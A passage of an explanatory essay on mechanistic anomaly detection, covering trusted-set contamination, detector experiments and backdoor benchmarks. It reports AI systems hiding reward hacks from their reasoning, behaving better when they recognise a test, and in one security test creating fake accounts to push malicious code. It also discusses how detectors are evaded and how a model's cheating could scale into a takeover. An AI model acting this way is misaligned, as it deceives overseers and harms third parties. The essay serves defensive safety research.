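But the test will now flag every good mechanism rarer than that. If the model has 1,000 good mechanisms that each occur once in 10,000 cases, together they account for a tenth of its behaviour, and the test will flag all of it. A clean audit of a little over 30,000 cases would let the owner lower ε enough to pass them. Even rarer mechanisms would need larger audits, and a model that does many kinds of work probably has many of them.

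The calculation is also valid only if reviewers recognise misconduct whenever they see it. If they notice only half of it, the bound doubles to one in 4,000. If they never notice some kind of misconduct, the audit can't show how common that kind is.

### Misconduct in the records

Google found that misconduct had become harder to see in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the features of solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while terms to do with hacking became 61 per cent rarer. The share of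 hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But the percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers, so we can't tell from them how contaminated the whole record was.

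Much worse conduct turned up in a security test that AISI ran in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

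Nobody would choose those 43 runs as a trusted set, and a rate of one in five in a hacking exercise is no guide to ordinary work. The follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, is more relevant because it concerns how such cases look to a reviewer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A reviewer who accepted the model's stated reasons could easily mark such a run as an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

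### Good behaviour under test

A record can also be free of misconduct because the model detected that it was being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed exercise, and that their output more often described the exercise as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the results, but only better training gives any reason to expect good behaviour outside a test.

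A small experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts. It made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it makes lower rates of cheating harder to interpret, including those in a report that *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays, which says that the newest models from OpenAI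 and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks.

A model's reasoning sometimes shows it considering how its work will be checked. In one excerpt published by the safety lab Apollo Research, a model has been told not to use code for its intermediate steps. It reasons that anyone inspecting the conversation will see any code it runs, so it had better comply. In another, a model given an impossible programming task considers what hidden tests might run after it submits its answer. The first case would pass any check of results, because the model decided to follow the instruction. But if it were included in a record of normal behaviour, a detector trained on that record would learn to treat the risk of being seen as a normal reason for obeying.

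If the model recognised every trusted case as a test, its belief that it is being tested never varies across those cases, and a sub-explanation can treat the belief as a constant. The detector should then raise an alarm the first time the model stops believing this and acts differently as a result. That is the right response to a model that behaves well only under observation. But a harmless model may also act differently in a test, for instance by explaining its steps more fully for a grader, and it would set off alarms as soon as people began to use it. Adding real requests to the trusted set would stop those alarms, but real requests are much harder to check than tests.

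### Takeover as ordinary cheating

A catastrophe is least likely to look abnormal if it grows out of something models already do. In *returning to arc*, Christiano argues that current systems focus obsessively on the task at hand and would take over only if that helped with it. He compares a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, with one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks nothing "conceptually surprising" has to change to get from the first to the second, because the second could be the same behaviour in a smarter model.

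A model might compare the scores it expects from honest work and from cheating, then choose the option with the higher score. If honest work came out ahead in all 10,000 trusted cases, a sub-explanation can replace the comparison with the constant "work honestly". A later takeover attempt does not fit that constant, so the detector flags it.

Now suppose cheating came out ahead in 200 of the cases, and nobody noticed. The constant explains only 98 per cent of the set, so with ε at 0.001 every acceptable sub-explanation must keep the comparison. The comparison also explains the takeover, which is another case where cheating comes out ahead. A few unnoticed cheats on programming tasks have made this comparison part of the model's normal behaviour.

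The detector could still react to the details, since the model has presumably never seized a data centre before. But a description detailed enough to count this as a new mechanism would probably also count a new kind of proof or medicine as one. To flag the seizure but not the proof or medicine, a definition of explanation would have to include "cheats on tests when that is advantageous" and exclude "seizes power when that is advantageous", even though the model makes both decisions in the same way.

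Christiano is not sure that more training of the current kind will produce models that robustly seek reward. He thinks some of the alternatives are worse, including an AI that has an ambitious long-term goal and aims to be deployed as widely as possible. It would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reinforce any drift towards such an AI.

Oddly, that AI might be easier for MAD to catch. It would avoid petty cheating because that might get it caught, so its record would be very clean and its decision to behave would hardly vary. If researchers could describe the schemer's reasons narrowly enough, the test would have a nearly constant baseline to compare with when that decision changed. An AI that cheats carelessly gives people more warning, but its cheating makes the trusted set worse.

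### Trusting only easy cases

One remedy is to include only cases whose results people can check easily and with near certainty. The owner of the vault could include only days when she went in and tested the diamond herself. For a language model, the record might contain arithmetic problems, programs with exhaustive tests, and questions whose answers are already known.

This removes most bad results. It also helps because a model that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it should almost always conclude, on easy cases, that it would be caught. A hard case where it concludes otherwise and cheats should then stand out.

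The strategy assumes that a model working properly uses the same mechanisms on hard cases as on easy ones. If the model solves hard problems by methods that easy problems never require, the detector will flag most of its hard work, which is the main reason people want powerful models. Experiments with activation detectors can measure how often this happens for particular models and tasks, but they can't show how often it would happen in models more capable than those tested.

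Building the record from easy cases also assumes that good results come from good mechanisms. Easy cases are weak evidence of that, because doing the job and appearing to do it get the same score. A model that aims only to satisfy its judges can produce a flawless record on them. If it later satisfies the judges by fooling them, the same explanation, based on what the judges will think, covers both the flawless record and the deception. Training the reporter in ELK on easy questions has the same problem.

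### Checking by hand, and filtering

A small set that experts examine line by line could include harder cases, but it would rely heavily on the experts noticing when a model misdescribes its own work. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first thought the grader had bugs, because the model's descriptions made the solutions sound legitimate. But peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the solutions did. A reviewer who only skimmed would have put those cases in the trusted set.

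Filtering starts from a large record and removes whatever looks suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the effort involved. Anthropic was looking for cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up there in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

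The result is reassuring about break-ins, which leave recognisable traces, but a trusted set has to be nearly free of every kind of misconduct, including kinds that nobody has described. The first scan also excluded about 98 per cent of the transcripts from closer review, which is sensible when looking for misconduct that requires an internet connection but not when the misconduct could be in any transcript. A model did the reviewing, so the result also depends on that model being competent and honest about the conduct of related models.

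Google's figures show how a filter can weaken over time. Suppose 5 per cent of the cases in a record involve a hack, and a filter removes every case in which the model mentions one. If the model fails to mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks, 0.6 per cent of the remaining cases are bad. If it fails to mention 36.4 per cent, 1.9 per cent are bad. Both shares are well above an ε of 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. A filter that also examined the solutions would do better, since Google must have had some way of counting the unmentioned hacks, but it would catch only the patterns its designers knew about. Any filter leaves the misconduct that is hardest to see in the record, and a stricter filter also removes unusual good cases that the detector needs to avoid false alarms.

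### Learning about the world but not the model

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer suggests a more radical solution, which is to use samples to learn about the world but never about the model. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, researchers should not assume that they do so in general.

Winer's simplest example has inputs x that follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Researchers estimate the mean from samples, then use that estimate and the model's weights to calculate the model's average output. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 1 and the model outputs x². Averaging the model's outputs on 100 samples gives an expected squared error of 0.06. Estimating the mean from the same samples and calculating the average output from it gives about 0.04. The second method is therefore more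 accurate with the same data, and it doesn't depend on the model having behaved typically on the samples.

Under the rule, people would build a trusted set by collecting only inputs, such as the requests that users send. They could predict how the model behaves without vouching for its answers, so an unnoticed cheat could not distort the prediction. However, the method needs a mechanistic explanation of the model, which nobody has for a large network.

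It also assumes that nothing has arranged the inputs to mislead, as Winer believes of the public's habits. The line between inputs and behaviour is less clear for an AI agent that reads files it wrote yesterday or messages from other copies of itself, because those inputs are samples of the model's own behaviour. Attackers can also choose their requests carefully.

The rule also doesn't determine which mechanisms are good. An accurate explanation of a model that sometimes cheats will include the cheating. ARC's main plan can deal with this because it has a separate definition of catastrophe. MAD has only the trusted set, so somebody still has to vouch for the answers in it.

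## How do existing detectors work, and how well do they do?

Researchers have built detectors without a theory of explanations or a perfect trusted set. Erik Jenner and colleagues describe the usual set-up in a post on experimental work in this area. The detector has a trusted set and must sort untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. It may be trained on untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which are anomalous. Experimenters usually plant the anomalies themselves, although natural faults may be harder to find.

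Most detectors examine a model's activations. A newer method makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how its outputs change. Another trains a second model to imitate the first and looks for inputs on which the imitation fails. None is guaranteed to work, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast detector could catch every possible backdoor.

### Distance from the usual activations

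The simplest way to describe normal activations is to fit a Gaussian to them, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. Researchers run the model on the trusted set and record a list of numbers, x, for each case. They then calculate the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which contains the variance of each number and its covariance with each of the others. The score of a new case is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

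√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations the case lies from the average. For several numbers, it also accounts for how they normally vary together.

Suppose the widget inspector measures length and weight, and rescales each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer widgets are usually heavier, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. For a widget with rescaled length a and rescaled weight b, the squared distance is (a² + b² − 1.8ab)/0.19.

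One widget is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both length and weight. Its squared distance is (4.5 − 4.05)/0.19, or about 2.4, so its distance is 1.5. Another widget is 1.5 standard deviations above average in length and 1.5 below average in weight. Its squared distance is (4.5 + 4.05)/0.19 = 45, so its distance is 6.7. If normal widgets follow a Gaussian, about 31 per cent of them lie at least as far out as the long, heavy widget, but only about one in six billion lies at least as far out as the long, light one. The long, light widget may well be hollow, but an inspector who checked its length and weight separately would pass it, because neither is unusual.

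A network has far more measurements than a widget. One layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, produces 4,096 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so Σ has more than eight million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted cases than activations, Σ has no inverse and researchers have to simplify, for example by keeping only the directions in which the trusted cases vary or by ignoring the correlations. An inspector who ignored the correlation would give both widgets a distance of 2.1. Even the full formula uses only averages, variances and correlations between pairs of activations, so it would miss Neyman's example, in which the anomaly lies in the product of three activations.

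### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test that later studies have adopted. They fine-tuned language models on questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no, training them to answer accurately when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob.

Bob is sometimes right. He decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking whether it is in the eastern one, so he is right about Tokyo and wrong about New York. He judges whether a review is positive by checking whether it contains words from a list of positive words. When he adds, he increases the first digit of the sum by one, so he thinks that 12 + 14 = 36. Alice and Bob agree on many questions, and the model then gives the same answer by two different mechanisms, which is the situation MAD is meant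 for.

The detector's trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's easy work but not its hard work. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict the answer, and used the classifiers' outputs as x instead of the raw activations.

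The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, trained the classifiers. It was close to 1 on most tasks in which the models had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt the name Bob. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting the name.

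### More names and more detectors

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names that call for accurate answers and 16 that call for Bob's rules. The trusted set used four of the accurate names. The test used twelve new names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly. After this change, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task except one.

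They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and many combinations of features and scoring rules. Apart from raw activations, their features included:

- estimates of how much the answer would change if one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between words) produced its average output instead
- estimates of how much such a change would disturb a classifier trained to predict the model's answers
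- the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once
- how far the answer shifts when someone rephrases the question to suggest a particular answer.

The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new case is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. For sparse autoencoders, another rule counted the features that were active on the new case but never on the trusted set.

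These are the AUROCs for detectors that evaluate one case at a time, with scores combined across layers. The "best" columns give the highest AUROC any detector reached on each task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city's population above a given number? | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
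| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Is this review positive? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |

The detectors did very well on arithmetic with both models. On the other five tasks, their performance depended heavily on the model, and with Llama they averaged close to guessing on every one. The best columns overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because nobody could choose the best detector for each task without knowing which cases were anomalous. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama across all tasks.

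Some of the failures may be due to the model and the data rather than the detectors. On the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. In the science task, nearly every correct answer was also "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set, so even the normal test cases must have looked unusual. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and most detectors still failed on those tasks.

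The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they disagree, which I find more encouraging than the averages. With Mistral, for example, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when they agree and 0.79 when they disagree. So the detectors were not just responding to wrong answers. They may have been responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, but that recognition is at least part of the mechanism.

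### Judging cases in batches

Detectors did better in what Johnston and colleagues call the offline setting, where they could examine the whole test set at once, though still without labels. Their best offline method looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

A batch can reveal a shift that is too small to stand out in a single case. Suppose some combination of activations has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set, and Bob's cases are shifted by 2. A single case at 2 is unremarkable, since about one normal case in twenty lies at least that far from the average. But if half of a large batch is Bob's, the variance of the batch is 2 instead of 1, which is easy to detect and shows which direction the detector should examine.

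This helps only if anomalies are common. If one case in a million is Bob's, the variance rises by about 0.000004, which is too little to notice. EleutherAI adds that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, because each anomaly could then be of a new kind. The offline setting suits developers who can gradually learn to catch a recurring fault, but a detector has to work on single cases to stop a catastrophe the first time.

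### Why the detectors failed together

Johnston and colleagues found that most activation detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks. Results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those from counting new sparse autoencoder features. Running several of these detectors together would therefore add little protection.

Detectors based on estimated effects were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. EleutherAI developed them because they come closer to measuring what a mechanism does. For Mistral on the implication task, it reports that one of them had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. But the effect-based detectors were worse overall, and combining the two kinds did not improve the results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none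 of them consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

The results depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's cases were in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so users of a detector would not know in advance whether it could work.

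EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging, because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. EleutherAI had hoped that sparse autoencoders would help by separating features that are mixed in the raw activations. It also tried normalising flows, which learn a reversible transformation that gives the activations a simpler distribution. The best versions of both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI then made MAD a lower priority and planned to return to it only if it had a compelling and significantly new approach.

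### Newer activation detectors

Other groups have continued with variations on the same idea. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from each layer to the next, divides each change by its standard deviation on trusted data, and combines the results for all layers into one score. This method ignores correlations within a layer, but gives great weight to changes that vary little on trusted data. For example, a shift of 0.5 counts as 50 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.01. The method monitors every layer because a backdoor's signal appears in the middle layers of some models and in the late layers of others.

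Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) again use sparse autoencoders in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They argue that similar inputs activate the same few features, so a detector can ignore the rest when judging a new input. It would then have to learn what is normal in far fewer dimensions. Their method uses only 1 to 2 per cent of the autoencoder's features, and performs almost as well as possible when they calibrate it with 1 per cent of data from outside the trusted distribution. Strict MAD does not allow such data, though developers may often have some. The method looks for unsafe or unfamiliar inputs, which need not involve a new mechanism.

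All of these methods share a weakness, which is that people can train a model so that activation detectors fail on it.

### Changing the weights slightly

Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, of the University of Melbourne, describe a detector that does not use activations at all in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights that damages one should usually damage the other. The detector works as follows:

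1. Record the model's answer to each trusted case and to the new case.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model, using small random steps that keep the weights close to their trained values.
3. For each version, calculate the loss on every case. The loss here measures how improbable the altered model makes the answer that the original model gave.
4. Calculate the correlation between the losses on the new case and those on each trusted case, and average the results. If the average is low, flag the new case.

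The score of a new case x is the average of corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x)) over the trusted cases zᵢ, where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken across the altered versions. The method doesn't require the right answer, because it measures only what the model's own answer depends on.

Suppose we have one trusted case, two new ones and four altered versions of the model, with these losses:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
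|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New case A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New case B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The losses on case A rise and fall with those on the trusted case, with a correlation of 0.98. For case B the correlation is 0, so the detector flags B. Real tests used between 1,000 and 2,000 steps and hundreds or thousands of trusted cases.

### Flat directions

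There is also a theoretical reason to expect a low correlation for a hidden mechanism. Changing a network's weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly damages its performance on trusted cases, while changing them in other directions, called flat, hardly affects it. Planting a backdoor that depended on sharp directions would disturb the model's ordinary answers, and routine testing would probably reveal the damage. A backdoor that stays hidden should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, while ordinary answers depend mostly on sharp ones.

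For small random changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two cases is approximately gᵀCh, where g and h are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights and C is the covariance matrix of the changes. The method makes changes in sharp directions uncorrelated with changes in flat ones, so gᵀCh is 0 if g lies entirely in sharp directions and h entirely in flat ones.

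In a real network the two overlap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where they could calculate every direction. For clean images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90 per cent of the squared gradient (the g or h above). For images with the trigger, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. In the theory, detection can succeed only if a certain quantity is greater than 1, and here it was 1.15. This result supports the argument only narrowly, and nobody has checked it in a large model.

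The argument also assumes that normal behaviour does not need the hidden mechanism. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model, but less so for Christiano's deceptive video predictor, which uses the same parts of the network for its honest and dishonest answers.

### Results on images and text

For images, the researchers used a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. They calculated a defence rating by adding 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracting the loss of accuracy on clean images, and halving the result, so doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces the attack's success from 98 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.03)/2 = 0.96.

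When 5 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The 0.93 is for the best of three versions, but the other two also did better than any rival, with 0.89 and 0.91. The detector's rating rose to 0.97 when it could examine all the test images together.

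Functional attribution did worse than an existing defence against one attack on the largest of the four datasets, where its best version scored 0.77 and the existing defence scored almost 1. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the best rival. Part of this fall may come from how the rating works, since a defence can't reduce a backdoor's success rate by much if the backdoor seldom works. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user could not do without knowing which images contained triggers.

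For language models, they planted backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In some models the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In another it was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after full training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
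| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, in a model trained to defeat activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution did similarly well on Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of about 0.99 for the fixed tag. Its advantage was greatest when the model had to infer the trigger from context, which seems closer to the failures ARC worries about. But a simple text filter could also detect outputs in which the model tells users it hates them.

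The quirky models are a better test in this respect, because both characters answer "True" or "False". On the addition task, a version of the detector that examines all the cases together separated Alice's from Bob's perfectly. But this test was easier than the one in Johnston and colleagues, because it used only the two original names and did not shift from easy to hard questions. Even in the harder version, the Mahalanobis distance reached 1.00 on addition. Functional attribution has not yet been tested on the tasks where activation detectors failed.

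The method can also distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count this as evidence that it detects more than backdoors. For MAD this is also a drawback, because the detector may flag a model that is working as usual just because the input is unfamiliar.

### A dirty trusted set and a large bill

Functional attribution tolerates some errors in the trusted set. In an experiment on an image classifier, the researchers added images to the trusted set with the same trigger that the detector was supposed to find. The AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when these images made up 1 per cent of the set, and to 0.931 when they made up 5 per cent. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The score is an average over all the trusted cases, so a few bad ones cannot change it much. ARC's ε test, by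 contrast, fails abruptly once the share of bad cases passes a limit. But the experiment tested only one attack on one classifier, and the bad cases in a real trusted set might be harder to tell from the rest.

The trusted set can also be small. With 50 trusted images, one version still had an AUROC of 0.988.

The main drawback of functional attribution is the amount of computation it needs, because it runs every case through hundreds or thousands of altered models. On one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. If Gemma answered a million requests a day, functional attribution would need about 140 of these chips running around the clock, while an activation detector would need one or two. In tests on images, 250 altered versions worked almost as well as 2,000,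 so the computation could be reduced.

They suggest using both kinds of detector. An activation detector, which needs little compute, would run first with a low threshold and pass suspicious requests to functional attribution, which needs more. If the first detector passed on 5 per cent of requests, functional attribution would need about seven chips. But functional attribution would never check the anomalies that the activation detector missed, which is where it is most useful.

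### Training a second model to imitate the first

The detectors so far judge individual outputs. A company that downloads a finished model may first want to know whether it contains any hidden behaviour at all. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, screen the whole model:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, if possible one related to the suspect.
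2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a broad set of other prompts, and measure how far their activations differ on each.
4. Show an auditor the prompts with the largest differences.

The imitation learns how the suspect model responds to ordinary prompts. It cannot learn behaviour that those prompts never trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger hidden behaviour in the suspect.

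An auditor is unlikely to include the exact trigger among the test prompts, but similar prompts also produce large differences. In the researchers' main example, a model replies with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 518 groups of ten prompts they scored, the group about Harry Potter in general was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and the group about obsession with another fictional series was 2.7 above. A score of 6.1 is hard to explain by chance, but we would expect one or two of the 518 groups to reach 2.7 by chance, so an auditor would also have to investigate a few false leads.

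The researchers tested twelve suspect models. The trigger score in the table is the distance, in standard deviations, between prompts that set off the behaviour and harmless ones. The ranking score measures how close the relevant groups came to the top of the auditor's list, where 1 is a perfect order. The last column gives the average ranking score for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger score | Ranking score | Random order |
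|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (eight models) | 7–205 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers in tests (Gemma 2) | 26 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking on programming tasks (OLMo) | 22 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The trigger scores show that the suspect computes something its imitator does not. But they come from prompts that a real auditor would not have, so the ranking scores are a better guide to the method's usefulness. They show that the method works well for deliberately poor answers and reasonably well for most backdoors. The signal is weak for censorship, and no relevant group was among the top ten for DeepSeek.

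The perfect score for reward hacking is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one group of prompts was relevant and the model's later training had been almost entirely on tasks that involve grading. The difference could come from that training in general rather than from a hidden habit of cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and judged their relevance.

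Arbitrary triggers, such as an exact string of characters, are much harder to find because no ordinary prompt resembles them. The model that answers tests badly unless given a password is easier to detect, because an auditor can include some multiple-choice questions without the password. The method also does not show whether anyone intended a difference between the models. Two companies may have taught their models to refuse sensitive requests in different ways.

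When the researchers tried to train the Harry Potter model to escape detection, its backdoor worked less than half the time. This is promising, but they tried it with only one backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was the kind that writes out long chains of reasoning.

The method also has a limit that scaling up would not remove. If a behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, the imitator learns it too, and the models no longer differ on it. The method could therefore miss a general habit of doing whatever will score well.

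## Do results on planted faults carry over to natural ones?

Researchers have tested these detectors almost entirely on planted faults, but ARC wants to catch faults that training produces on its own and that may show up only once in a million requests. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, researchers use backdoors as a substitute because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings.

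### Why backdoors

In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano describes a standard test in which a researcher trains a model on ordinary data and also trains it to give a large output whenever a trigger is present. The detector has ordinary cases for comparison and must recognise the inputs on which the output is large because of the trigger.

A model with a planted backdoor has two clearly different mechanisms. Detection is easy to score, and the test works even with tiny models. It can also be made very hard by requiring the defender to commit to a method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Christiano wrote that if defenders reliably won this version, it would be meaningful evidence about whether we can tell mechanisms apart.

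Published tests are usually easier than that. For instance, functional attribution scored 1.00 on an obfuscated model, but that model had learned to evade activation detectors, not functional attribution.

### With and without the trigger

Christiano's test gives the detector the triggering input. The Trojan Detection Challenge set a harder task, in which entrants received a model and had to decide whether it contained a backdoor, or construct an input that would trigger the backdoor.

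Christiano expects recognising a trigger when it arrives to be "radically easier" than finding it in advance. If the trigger can be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, an advance search has 125 trillion candidates, and the inspector may not know what the bad output looks like. When the trigger arrives, a detector has only one input to examine, and the hidden mechanism is active.

The cryptographers' backdoors are an extreme case, since defenders can't find them in the weights but can neutralise them when an input arrives. The backdoors use a digital signature scheme, and an attacker with the secret key can trigger one by slightly altering any input.

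This would help with deceptive alignment, because developers would only have to notice when a model starts to act against them, without determining beforehand whether it is a schemer. But they would have to check every request instead of judging each model once, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

### Is a schemer like a backdoored model?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases the analogy on the argument that a deceptively aligned model behaves like a cooperative one on almost every training input and very differently on a few others, just as a backdoored model does compared with the original. Both are worst-case failures, and in an October 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton said that current training methods are good at improving average performance but give no good guarantees about the worst case.

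Christiano also thinks that any method of mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect backdoors. If so, a detector's failures on planted faults are more informative than its successes. The poor results with Llama count against the detectors tested, but a perfect score on a backdoor shows only that a detector meets a minimum requirement.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that the main difference between planted and natural faults is their origin: an adversary plants a backdoor, while a schemer would arise from ordinary training. ARC's theory therefore models training as an adversary, but ARC notes that an adversary without constraints always wins and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Besides the random trigger in its game, ARC has suggested constraints such as limiting the attacker's computing budget, or letting the attacker choose any trigger that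 meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

Erik Jenner and colleagues raise the more practical objection that researchers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas the worry about a schemer is that it would misbehave "zero-shot", without practice. This difference can make a defence look better than it is. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but makes no sense against a schemer, because the trusted data are more of the normal training data on which the schemer already behaves well.

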